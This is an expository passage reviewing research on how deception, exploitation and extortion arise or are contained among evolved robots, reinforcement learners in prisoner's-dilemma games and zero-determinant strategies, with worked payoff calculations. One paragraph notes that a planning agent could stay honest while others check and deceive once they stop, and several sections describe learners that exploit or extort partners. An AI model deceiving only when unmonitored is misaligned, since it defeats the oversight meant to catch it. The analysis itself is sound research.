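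The behaviour that survived against selection in this experiment, lighting up at the food, helped others. Whether rare deception could survive in the same way depends on what opposes it. Suppose deceivers lose out because some of their partners check what they are told, and checking takes effort. As deceivers become rare, checking is seldom worth the effort and declines. So far this matches the robots, whose response to blue light declined as the light became less informative.

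But a deceiver gains when nobody checks, whereas a signalling robot only stops losing when nobody responds. Suppose deceiving a trusting partner earns 0.3 points more than honesty, and deceiving a partner who checks earns 1 point less. If a share v of partners check, the deceiver's advantage is 0.3(1 − v) − v, which is positive when v is below about 23 per cent. Below that share, selection favours deceivers, so they can spread without a steady supply of mutants. If detection improves as deceivers become more common, selection alone can also sustain a minority of them.

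Weaker selection would therefore preserve rare deception only while deception is slightly disadvantageous. Once deception becomes advantageous, selection preserves it even without mutation.

Mitri proposes a related parallel with societies that police cheating. Less cheating would weaken selection for policing, and less policing would let cheating recover, so both would persist at low levels. Mitri did not test this with robots, but supports it with other researchers' mathematical models, in which mutation maintains both behaviours.

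Evolved robots can lose a useful ability when selection for it weakens. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) describe predator and prey robots that evolved against each other. At one stage the predators caught their prey so quickly that they hardly ever reached a wall, and they lost the ability to avoid walls. The prey then evolved to wait and back away, and later returned to a variant of an earlier strategy, driving along the walls at full speed. No strategy on either side remained stable. The loss of wall avoidance resembles the loss of retaliation in populations where nobody defects, although these robots had no cooperation to exploit.

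### What robots add to equations

When the Lausanne robots crowded together to feed, their lights marked the food, a cue that nobody had designed. A modeller could write equations for this effect, but would first have to know that crowding mattered. Mitri argues that the simulation included crowding only because it reproduced real robots in a physical space. An analysis that looked only for the best strategy would also have predicted no signalling at the food, and so would have missed the variation that mutation maintained.

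Floreano and colleagues also loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as their simulated counterparts had. This supports the simulation's physics, but the outcome still depends on the design of the task. Mitri suggests that several food sources might have changed the outcome, because robots would then do best to look for moderate crowds, a sign of food with room to spare. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) considers evolutionary robotics useful for testing and generating hypotheses about evolving populations, but notes serious limits on the deeper questions it can address.

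The experiments provide little evidence about agents that plan, because any misleading lights came from selection and not from a robot's intention to mislead. The robots' networks had no layer between inputs and outputs, and did not learn during a robot's lifetime. Their only memory was a trace of the last contact with food or poison, which faded to less than 5 per cent of its strength within three seconds. A robot could not remember which robot had misled it, predict how another would respond, or light up in one place to feed undisturbed in another.

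In Blythe and Scott-Phillips's simulation, communication never emerged unless agents already used their lights at food or already moved towards lights. They argue that people are an exception, because people can show that they are trying to communicate. Agents with that ability could presumably also start to mislead each other before a useful cue had evolved.

A planning agent can also resume a behaviour it has given up without needing a mutation. It can stay honest while others are checking and deceive them as soon as they stop. Even a small expected gain may lead it to change its behaviour, whereas selection among the robots was too imprecise to remove behaviour that only slightly reduced their fitness. The share of robots that still signalled is therefore not an estimate of how many planning agents would deceive.

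## Reinforcement learners in social dilemmas

Unlike the Lausanne robots, a reinforcement learner can start to defect, stop, and start again as its rewards change. A population of such learners can therefore become exploitative without gaining any new members, and it can also learn to cooperate again. The outcome depends largely on how partners respond to a defection and on whether agents can choose their partners.

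### Learning to choose partners

Anastassacos and colleagues simulated a society of 20 Q-learners, each with two neural networks. One network picked a partner based on the last move of each of the 19 other agents. The other chose whether to cooperate or defect based only on the current partner's last move. Agents learned only from the game's payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection).

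When agents met at random, they quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. When they could choose partners, the society went through several phases, shown in the table as averages over 14 runs.

| Episodes (approximate) | Main development |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | Almost all agents learn to defect |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Agents learn to pick partners who have just cooperated, and mostly defect against them |
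| 5,000 to 10,000 | More agents retaliate, exploitation falls and mutual cooperation rises |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome |
| After 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation, and most agents play tit-for-tat (TFT) |

Anastassacos and colleagues use "deception" in their plots to mean being exploited, so the frequency of this outcome does not measure how often agents misled each other.

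### Why better choices first favoured defectors

An agent that picks a partner who cooperates with probability z averages 1 + 3z points if it defects and 3z if it cooperates. If one partner in ten cooperates and the agent picks at random, defecting earns 1.3 points on average. If the agent can reliably find a cooperator, defecting earns 4. Choosing partners therefore triples the return to defecting, with no change in the number of cooperators.

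Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating at every value of z, so better selection does not by itself change the incentive to defect, but it does concentrate exploitation on the few agents that cooperate. In episode 2,500, these agents were chosen far more often than the others, yet they earned about as much as the defectors. A cooperator gets 0 from each agent that chooses it in order to exploit it, so being chosen more often raises its payoff only when some of the agents choosing it cooperate.

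Exploration helped bring about that change. Agents that occasionally cooperated at random with a cooperative partner got 3 points, and others became more likely to pick them. Once enough agents had learned to cooperate with cooperators, agents began to benefit from being picked more often. Other agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected, and exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000.

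### Why unconditional cooperators earned most

During the shift to cooperation, agents that always cooperated (ALLC) earned more on average than tit-for-tat (TFT) agents, although the TFT agents were holding defectors back. Agents could see each other's last move, so when a TFT agent punished a defector by defecting, others avoided it as if it had exploited somebody. ALLC agents never defected, so they weren't avoided in this way. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe the same weakness in "image scoring", a reputation system that lowers an agent's standing for every defection, whoever the victim was.

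The society's "TFT" was a form of indirect reciprocity, because each agent responded to how its partner had treated the last agent that partner met. An agent that justifiably punished another could then be punished by a third agent that was not involved in the original conflict.

Agents can learn to defect even when careful partner choice makes defectors earn less in total. Imagine one defector among 19 ALLC agents that only ever pick cooperators. Each round, the defector gets 4 points from the partner it picks, and nobody picks it. A cooperator averages 6 points, 3 from its own pick and 3 from being picked. But the defector earns 4 points per game and the cooperators about 3. The learning rule of Anastassacos and colleagues updates the estimate for a move with the payoff of a single game plus the discounted value of the next situation, so playing more games does not directly raise that estimate.

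Retaliation lowers a defector's payoff per game. If a fraction a of the visible cooperators are ALLC and the rest play TFT, a known defector averages 1 + 3a points against the partner it picks, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation when a is below two thirds. TFT agents therefore protect ALLC agents, which earn more than their protectors. In the mathematical models, this advantage lets ALLC displace TFT until defection is advantageous again. Anastassacos and colleagues also saw the number of ALLC agents rise once ALLD (always defect) had become unpopular, but the society remained mostly cooperative in the period they report.

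They argue that a defector could not tell an ALLC agent from a TFT agent that had just cooperated, because both showed the same last move. But the network that picked partners had a separate output for each of the other agents, so it could have learned that picking one particular agent usually earned 4 points. This might explain why agent 16 did well by defecting while defectors as a group did badly.

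### How exploration keeps defection alive

The agents' 5 per cent exploration rate would by itself make only 2.5 per cent of moves defections. But among TFT agents, each random defection leads to more defections, because the next partner retaliates and then looks like a defector itself.

A simple calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose a share a of the agents play ALLC, the rest play TFT, partners meet at random, and every agent makes a random move with probability ε. In the long run, the share x of moves that are defections satisfies

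x = ε/2 + (1 − ε)(1 − a)x.

The first term is random defection, and the second is retaliation by TFT agents whose partner has just defected. The table gives x for three exploration rates.

| Share of ALLC agents | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |

Without agents that always cooperate (ALLC), retaliation spreads until half of all moves are defections, even if exploration is very rare. ALLC agents stop the spread because they cooperate even with a partner that has just defected. Partner choice should reduce defection, since agents avoid recent defectors, but it cannot eliminate it because an agent in bad standing still picks partners of its own.

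In this calculation, a society needs some ALLC agents to contain retaliation and some TFT agents to deter exploiters. This result also fits what Anastassacos and colleagues found when they varied the exploration rate. More exploration moved the society through its phases faster but left it less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, agents rarely discovered that cooperating could benefit them, so the society never became cooperative, even with twice as many episodes.

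Exploration thus helps cooperators while they are rare and harms them once they are common, which is a reason to reduce it during training. Dasgupta and Musolesi did this in their experiments, lowering the rate of random moves in the dilemma from 89 per cent to a minimum of 1 per cent.

### Fresh learners and fixed partners

When agents learn alongside one another, their partners' behaviour keeps changing, so it is hard to tell what taught an agent to exploit or cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided this problem in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* by pairing new agents with partners whose strategies were fixed. The new agents learned to exploit pure cooperators and to cooperate with reciprocators.

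The game was Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a grid of 25 squares. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2. Together, they do best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

TFT cannot simply copy the last move in such a game, because no single step is "cooperate" or "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore first trained two policies. One maximised a player's own points and learned to grab every coin, and the other maximised the two players' combined points and left the other's coins alone. Their reciprocator starts with the cooperative policy and works as follows:

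1. After each step by the partner, it simulates how the game would continue from that step and from the step a cooperator would have taken.
2. It adds the partner's estimated gain from the difference to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained.
4. It then returns to the cooperative policy and starts a new total.

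One can calculate the gain from exploiting a pure cooperator in Coins from the published measures. Two pure cooperators get about 68 points each. If one player grabs every coin instead, it gets about 109 and the cooperator falls to −56. A selfish learner therefore has an incentive to switch, even though the pair's combined score drops from 136 to 53.

A partner that always cooperated with the reciprocator earned 33 points more than one that always grabbed. Two reciprocators earned 63 points each, almost as much as two pure cooperators. A stricter version, which switched permanently to grabbing if its partner ever departed from the cooperative step it expected, earned only 2 points against itself, as little as two selfish players. It treated harmless differences in movement as defection, whereas the reciprocator responded only to what a step was worth to the partner.

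Some exploitation can persist even against the reciprocator. A partner can take small gains that stay below the threshold, and a persistent defector gains again each time the reciprocator returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lengthening the punishment after each relapse, which would reduce this gain but make mistaken punishments more damaging.

### When both sides learn

When both partners are learning, mutual exploitation can undo existing cooperation. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, studied learners that adjust their strategy slightly in whichever direction would most improve their payoff against the current partner. Two such learners that start with always-cooperate (ALLC) end in mutual defection, but two that start with tit-for-tat (TFT) continue to cooperate. Both pairs cooperate equally often at first,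 but an ALLC player's partner loses nothing by cooperating less.

In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) argue that independent learners end up in mutual defection because one-sided exploitation is possible. An agent defects both to gain from a cooperative partner and to avoid a loss if the partner defects. If only mutual cooperation and mutual defection occurred, the learners would discover that cooperation brings a higher reward.

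Badjatiya and colleagues' remedy is to have each agent also learn from an imagined episode in which both players repeat their last moves for several steps. With the payoffs used by Anastassacos and colleagues, five imagined repetitions without discounting give each player 15 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while an exploiter gets 20 and its victim 0. The victim therefore learns to defect sooner, which ends the exploitation and leaves both players with a low payoff that they can improve only by cooperating. Badjatiya and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned to cooperate in several simple games and in a small version of Coins. But the imagined episode also makes exploitation look even better to the exploiter, so the method depends on the victim defecting quickly and would not deter an agent whose partner never retaliates.

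Changing partners can have a similar effect without changing the agents' rewards. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners that began with random strategies. A strategy set the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Encounters lasted 10,000 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. When learners stayed in fixed pairs, most pairs ended close to mutual defection. When they met a new random partner after every encounter, the population's average payoff first fell and then climbed to 3, the level of full cooperation.

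Cooperation fell at first because strategies generally moved towards ALLD, but some strategies close to TFT survived. A defector that met one of them could raise its payoff by cooperating more. Since partners kept changing, a few reciprocators could influence many defectors, whereas in fixed pairs each could influence only one. As cooperation spread, the strategies also became more forgiving, but not enough to make exploitation profitable again.

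This recovery requires reciprocators at the start. McAvoy and colleagues note that if all learners began with ALLD, mixing would never lead them out of it. Wolfe and Plotkin, whose 2,500 learners also followed their own payoffs, found that a population with equal learning rates ended at ALLD. Their model used a donation game, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that random mixing does not guarantee cooperation. Some learning methods go beyond reciprocating and are designed to influence how a partner learns.

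### Punishment and the return of free-riding

A tit-for-tat player punishes by withdrawing cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave agents a separate way to punish, so they could penalise a defector without defecting themselves. Five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and each experiment ran 20 times. After every round, agents decided whether to punish their own partner (direct punishment) or, in other versions, somebody else's partner (third-party punishment). In some versions, agents chose partners by reputation at the start of each episode, while in the others, partners were assigned at random.

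Punishing reduced the punisher's score by 10 points and the target's by 3. In the first reward scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, a net loss of 3. None of the populations learned to punish or cooperate under this scheme, even when punishing improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners. In the second scheme, the punisher got 12 points back, a net gain of 2, and all the populations became cooperative. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depended on an outside reward larger than the punisher's loss.

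Even with that reward, direct punishment worked badly at first. Agents often punished cooperators, so nobody had a reason to cooperate. From about episode 140 they began to learn that punishing defectors was beneficial, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Punishment then became much rarer because few defectors remained. After about episode 750, populations without partner selection went through what Dasgupta and Musolesi call "minor fluctuations", in which cooperation rose, free-riding returned, and punishment rose in response.

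Dasgupta and Musolesi suggested that less punishment means less pressure to cooperate. Their measure of punishment is not quite enough to establish this, because it is the share of all decisions on whether to punish that end in punishment, and that share falls automatically when defectors become rare. The pressure on a potential defector depends on the chance that a given defection is punished. If defecting gains 1 point and punishment takes away 3, that chance must be above one third to make defecting a net loss on average. Even if every defection were punished, the total number of punishments could fall almost to zero as defections became rare.

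It may nevertheless have fallen, because a network that seldom meets a defector gets little training in deciding whether to punish one, and its estimates for that situation may become unreliable. Placing a few defectors in the trained populations at different times would show whether agents had stopped punishing them. The published curves are averages of 20 runs, so the fluctuations in individual runs may also have been larger than "minor".

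The fluctuations did not appear when agents combined direct punishment with partner selection. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that partner selection smooths them out. Agents can penalize others by not choosing them as partners, without giving up any reward, so this penalty can continue even when agents rarely punish directly.

A defector could in principle exploit the rules for reputation. Cooperating added 1 point to an agent's reputation, defecting subtracted 1, and punishing a defector added 2. An agent that defected against another defector and then punished it therefore gained 1 point overall, as much as an agent that cooperated. This does not seem to have misled the learners for long, since by the end they nearly always picked agents that mostly cooperated.

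Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward. Agents that could punish third parties never completely stopped punishing cooperators, which reduced the rewards of both the punisher and the punished. Total reward was highest in populations with direct punishment and partner selection.

### Refusing to play with defectors

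In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let two agents play only if both agreed, whereas an agent in the society of Anastassacos and colleagues could not refuse a partner that picked it. They placed 900 learners on a square grid, where each could play only with its four nearest neighbours. In every round, an agent chose which neighbours to accept and whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them.

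Each player scored 1 point for mutual cooperation, b points for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 for any other outcome. Cooperators therefore outscore defectors only if they have more than b times as many cooperating partners as defectors do. When b is 1.20, they need over 20 per cent more.

At b = 1.20, cooperators had a much larger advantage. They averaged 3.52 points and defectors 1.44, equivalent to about 3.5 cooperating partners for a cooperator and 1.2 for a defector. Agents learned to connect with cooperative neighbours, and cooperators formed clusters in which defectors could reach only the cooperators at the edge. In the first ten episodes, neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for neighbouring defectors.

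Ren and Zeng trained separate populations at different values of b, the temptation to defect. At the end of training, cooperators made up 98.7 per cent of agents at b = 1.20 but only 29.4 per cent at b = 1.26, so a small increase in temptation was enough to make defectors the majority. Within each population, cooperation fell early in training, when agents had not yet learned whom to avoid, and then recovered to a level that depended on b.

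Unlike those of other learners, the agents' rewards included a comparison with what the opposite move earned on average across the whole population, so they did not learn only from their own payoffs. This may have helped them learn to refuse defectors, because a cooperator gets 0 whether it refuses a defector or is exploited by one, and the game's payoffs therefore give it no immediate reason to refuse.

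### Populations with mixed moral rewards

Some learners defect because defection earns them more reward whatever their partners do. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. They used nine types of agent with different rewards, and each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. The agents learned for 30,000 episodes, with the same payoffs as in the work of Anastassacos and colleagues and a similar way of choosing partners. The right-hand column below follows from the reward formulas for a single game.

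| Type of agent | What it gets rewards for | Conduct this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Defect |
| Utilitarian | A high combined payoff | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | Nothing, but it loses 5 points for defecting against a partner that last cooperated | Cooperate with cooperators, treat defectors either way |
| Equality | Equal payoffs | Match the partner's move |
| Kindness | Cooperating | Always cooperate |
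| Anti-utilitarian | A low combined payoff | Always defect |
| Malicious deontological | Defecting against a partner that last cooperated | Exploit cooperators, treat defectors either way |
| Inequality | Unequal payoffs | Do the opposite of the partner |
| Aggression | Defecting | Always defect |

Tennant and colleagues report that certain types of moral agent led selfish agents to cooperate more. The reward formulas suggest that good intentions alone would not have this effect. Cooperating raises the combined payoff by 2 points even if the partner defects, so a utilitarian agent has no immediate reason to retaliate. It resembles the pure cooperator that newcomers learned to exploit in Coins. An equality agent can teach a selfish partner to cooperate because it tends to answer defection with defection, although it receives the same reward when both defect as when both cooperate.

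A deontological agent receives the same reward whether it punishes defectors or forgives them, so it could learn to do either. It could therefore lose its willingness to retaliate, as populations can through neutral drift in the mathematical models.

The antisocial types could keep exploitation going in a population that had made it unprofitable. An aggression agent gets 5 points for each defection regardless of what others do, so retaliation that lowers its game payoff will not change its behaviour, and other agents can only avoid it. An inequality agent would make avoidance less effective. It is rewarded equally for exploiting and being exploited, so defectors could still find a partner in it.

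### Short memories and small networks

Anastassacos and colleagues used a playing network with 256 hidden units, but its only input was the partner's last move. It therefore had to learn only four values, those of cooperating and defecting after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. A larger network would not have allowed a more elaborate strategy. Apart from random moves, agents could play only ALLC, ALLD, TFT or reverse TFT, which does the opposite of what the partner last did.

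Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that judging agents by one move allows another kind of exploitation, in which an agent occasionally cooperates to attract a partner and then defects. Anastassacos and colleagues did not explore this strategy, and their agents could hardly have learned it, because using it deliberately requires an agent to take its own last move into account, which the playing network did not receive as input. Reverse TFT came closest, since it regained a good standing by cooperating with defectors and lost it by exploiting cooperators, but the agents abandoned it early.

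The payoffs show when such a strategy would have been worth learning. Suppose an agent alternates between cooperating and defecting from one game to the next, and a share a of its partners play ALLC while the rest play TFT. After cooperating, it can exploit any partner for 4 points. After defecting, it cooperates to restore its standing and gets 3 points from an ALLC partner but 0 from a TFT partner. It averages (4 + 3a)/2 points per game, which is more than the 3 points for steady cooperation only if a is above two thirds. Open defection has the same threshold, but below it, alternating earns more. When half of the partners play ALLC, alternating earns 2.75 points per game, compared with 2.5 for ALLD.

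Longer memories helped cooperators in Ren and Zeng's experiments. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds remained largely cooperative, but cooperation among agents that remembered only the latest round fell from 64 to 19 per cent. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents need some memory to maintain cooperation in their games, but that mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much they remember. A longer memory could also help an exploiter that cooperates for several rounds before defecting.

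Agents that remembered only one move and learned only from their payoffs found cooperative partners and exploited them, so this behaviour requires neither planning nor an understanding of what a partner believes. The later cooperation is harder to generalise from, because these agents could not learn to alternate or to build trust before defecting.

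## Extortion of partners who adapt

The learners trained against fixed partners in Coins exploited pure cooperators and cooperated with reciprocators. A partner can exploit this adaptation through extortion, which means making cooperation the learner's most profitable choice while keeping most of the gains. Extortion does not require deception, because cooperating remains the learner's best reply even if it knows the extortioner's strategy.

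### Fixing the ratio between two payoffs

A player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered the strategies that do this. They call them zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof. If a player's surplus is its average payoff minus the payoff for mutual defection, an extortion strategy enforces

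own surplus = χ × partner's surplus,

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. At χ = 1 the division is equal, and tit-for-tat (TFT) is one of the strategies that enforce it.

The table shows a strategy with χ = 3 for Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round, own move first | Chance of cooperating next | Change from own last move | Own surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
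|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Since the chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1, the changes must average zero over a long match. The last column then averages zero too, so the player's surplus is three times its partner's. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a similar, general proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

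Press and Dyson prove that the partner cannot escape the relationship between the two players' payoffs by remembering more rounds or by changing its strategy quickly. They also describe strategies that hold the partner's average payoff at any chosen level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player could switch slowly among these strategies to reward its partner for whatever behaviour the player wanted. No player can fix its own payoff this way.

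### Why an adapting partner gives in

With χ = 3, the partner always gets a quarter of the combined surplus, so it can raise its own payoff only by raising the total. If the partner always defects, the match settles into mutual defection and both players get 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the partner averages 1.91 while the extortioner averages 3.73. Cooperating nearly doubles the partner's payoff, but it still gets much less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

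A greedier extortioner gives its partner less reason to cooperate. At χ = 5, the highest possible average payoffs are 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. As χ grows without limit, these payoffs approach 4.33 and 1, and the partner's gain from cooperating approaches zero.

Press and Dyson simulated a partner that repeatedly adjusted its strategy in small steps that raised its own payoff. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, the partner ended up giving the extortioner the maximum payoff in every run they tried, though they did not prove that this always happens. By their formulas, a partner that starts by always defecting has no incentive to begin cooperating if mutual defection gives a higher payoff than the average of the payoffs from exploiting and being exploited.

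A partner can also refuse to be extorted. Tit-for-tat (TFT) does so automatically because it gives both players the same average payoff, which the extortion relationship allows only when both surpluses are zero. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Refusing benefits the partner only if the extortioner notices and lowers its demand.

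### Extortioners in a population

When two extortioners meet, each forces its own surplus to be χ times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. The table gives average payoffs per round in a long donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and χ = 2.

| Own strategy | Against an extortioner | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| ALLC | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
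| ALLD | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A rare extortioner invades a population of unconditional cooperators (ALLC), but stops gaining on them once extortioners make up a quarter of the population, because both types then earn 0.9. Defectors (ALLD) would earn 1.5 in this mixture, so they can invade it.

Extortioners can nevertheless help a population to leave defection. They earn as much as defectors when no cooperators are present, so they can become common by neutral drift. By the payoffs above, a lone ALLC player does better than both types once extortioners exceed 62.5 per cent of the population. Hilbe and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. With only this strategy and ALLD available, the population could remain in defection for a long time. Adding extortioners or TFT players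 let the population escape, and win-stay, lose-shift then took over.

In simulations that included every strategy with a memory of one round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. An extortioner never earns less than the partner it is playing, so in a population of two it cannot fall behind. In a larger population, its partners also play one another, and their earnings from those games can put them ahead of the extortioner.

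Extortioners could avoid payoffs of zero when they meet if they recognised each other. *The Art of War* cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable but can succeed when they identify their opponents. If extortioners in the example cooperated fully with each other, they would always earn more than ALLC players and would displace them. A defector would then benefit if it could copy the mark that extortioners use to recognise each other.

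Extortion also does better when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners then never meet. Hilbe and colleagues found that neither population could extort the other if both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts and did better at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The hosts succeeded because they changed slowly. An extortioner whose partners have learned always to cooperate can earn still more by defecting (2 instead of 1.2 in the table), but if it does, they have no further reason to cooperate.

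### Generous strategies and rising stakes

Within a single population, selection tends to replace extortion with generosity. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe generous strategies, which ensure that either both players get the full payoff for mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than its partner. Suppose cooperating takes 1 from a player and gives its partner 3, so that mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round. A generous strategy can then hold the partner's shortfall to 60 per cent of the generous player's. A partner that always defects gets 0.67 per round instead of 2, while the generous player loses 0.22, so the partner has good reason to cooperate. Two generous players get 2 each per round, while two extortioners get nothing.

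A strategy can be only so generous and still resist invasion. In a population of N players under weak selection, no mutant has a selective advantage over a generous strategy if the partner's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's, or about 51 per cent when N is 100. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, 1,000 populations that began with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies evolved, on average, to generosity. When every one-round strategy was available, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the generous strategies that met the condition above as expected by chance. But those strategies are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so populations were not necessarily generous most of the time. Other cooperative strategies can also replace the generous ones by neutral drift.

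These results assume fixed payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs evolve along with strategies. Players could increase the benefit b they got from a partner's cooperation, but the cost c of their own cooperation then rose too, with b = 1.25c + 1.75. Populations of 100 started at b = 3 and c = 1 and soon cooperated. Among cooperators, a mutant with higher b and c earns more because b − c rises. But b/c falls, which makes it harder for cooperative strategies to resist defectors.

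For example, under Stewart and Plotkin's conditions, win-stay, lose-shift resists every mutant under strong selection only if the benefit of cooperation, b, is more than twice its cost, c. As the stakes rise, this condition fails once c exceeds 2.33, at which point mutual cooperation yields 2.33 per round, up from the original 2. In the simulations, defectors came to dominate even as the potential reward for cooperating grew, and average payoffs often fell. The result depends on how benefits and costs are linked. Cooperation remained stable when b could rise without c, and it became more common when each player's own costs rose faster than its benefits.

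In another version, players whose partners defected could evolve to recover part of the benefit they had lost. Cooperation again collapsed, but the few remaining cooperators then evolved to recover more, until players did better by cooperating with a defector than by also defecting. Players who took turns cooperating came to dominate the populations.

### Extortion on networks

Whether extortioners help cooperators also depends on how agents choose new strategies. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on square grids and other networks. When players copied successful neighbours, extortioners died out wherever cooperators could survive. Where cooperators could not survive, defectors usually took over.

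The outcome changed when players instead compared their current payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would earn against the same neighbours. Cooperation disappeared at b = 1.09 when players could only cooperate or defect, but some cooperators survived up to b = 2 when extortion was also available, unless χ was too large.

Extortioners first spread among defectors by drift and form small clusters. Suppose b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and χ = 1.5, and a player's four neighbours are all extortioners or defectors. Cooperating earns the player 0.73 from each extortioner and loses 0.5 to each defector, so it yields a net gain if at least two of the four are extortioners. Imitation cannot introduce cooperation to a region without cooperators, because players there have none to copy. Once cooperators have spread, defecting again earns a higher payoff than cooperating, and the cycle restarts.

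A follow-up paper, *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), added tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. On regular networks, win-stay, lose-shift took over when b was low. At higher values, defectors invaded first, extortioners and tit-for-tat players then spread among them by drift, and unconditional cooperators followed, leaving all five strategies coexisting. Extortion in these models sustains some cooperation while also keeping exploiters in the population.

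### Learning that anticipates a partner's learning

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its partner as part of the environment. Researchers later developed opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its own behavior will change what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced an early version, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its strategy will affect the partner's next update and includes that effect when it adjusts the strategy. The agent has to assume how the partner learns, and this assumption is wrong if the partner is making the same kind of calculation.

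Model-free opponent shaping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need such a formula. An agent using it treats a series of matches as one long game, with its partner learning between matches, and finds by trial and error what earns it the most over the series. But the agent must learn slowly while its partner updates often.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn to shape each other without either arrangement. Their agents were small recurrent networks that took the whole history of a match as input. The networks' weights changed only during training, but the agents could still adapt during a match, which is called in-context learning.

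Matches lasted 100 rounds and used donation game payoffs with b = 2 and c = 1. In the main experiment, each learner played half of its matches against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues trained one set of agents with a standard method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and another with a new one, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which the agent predicts the course of the match and simulates 15 rounds ahead to compare moves.

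| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Only against random fixed strategies | The agent learns to find the best reply within a match |
| New agent against a frozen copy of that agent | The new agent learns to extort it |
| Two such extortioners against each other | Both move towards cooperation |
| Half against another learner, half against random fixed strategies | The learners cooperate with each other |
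| The same mixture, with information about the opponent | Mutual defection |
| Only against another learner | Mutual defection |

The frozen agent could be extorted because it had learned to adapt to each opponent by finding the most profitable reply. An opponent that rewarded cooperation slightly could therefore get it to cooperate on unequal terms. The agent adapted within each match, while its opponent's weights changed only between matches. This difference in speed is much like that between the microbes and their hosts.

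The extortioner trained with A2C averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation, so it clearly exploited its partner. The PPI extortioner took the larger share but averaged only about 0.9, less than it would have earned from full mutual cooperation. Cooperating unconditionally would probably not have earned it 1 point per round either, since the frozen agent's best reply would have been to defect.

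### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

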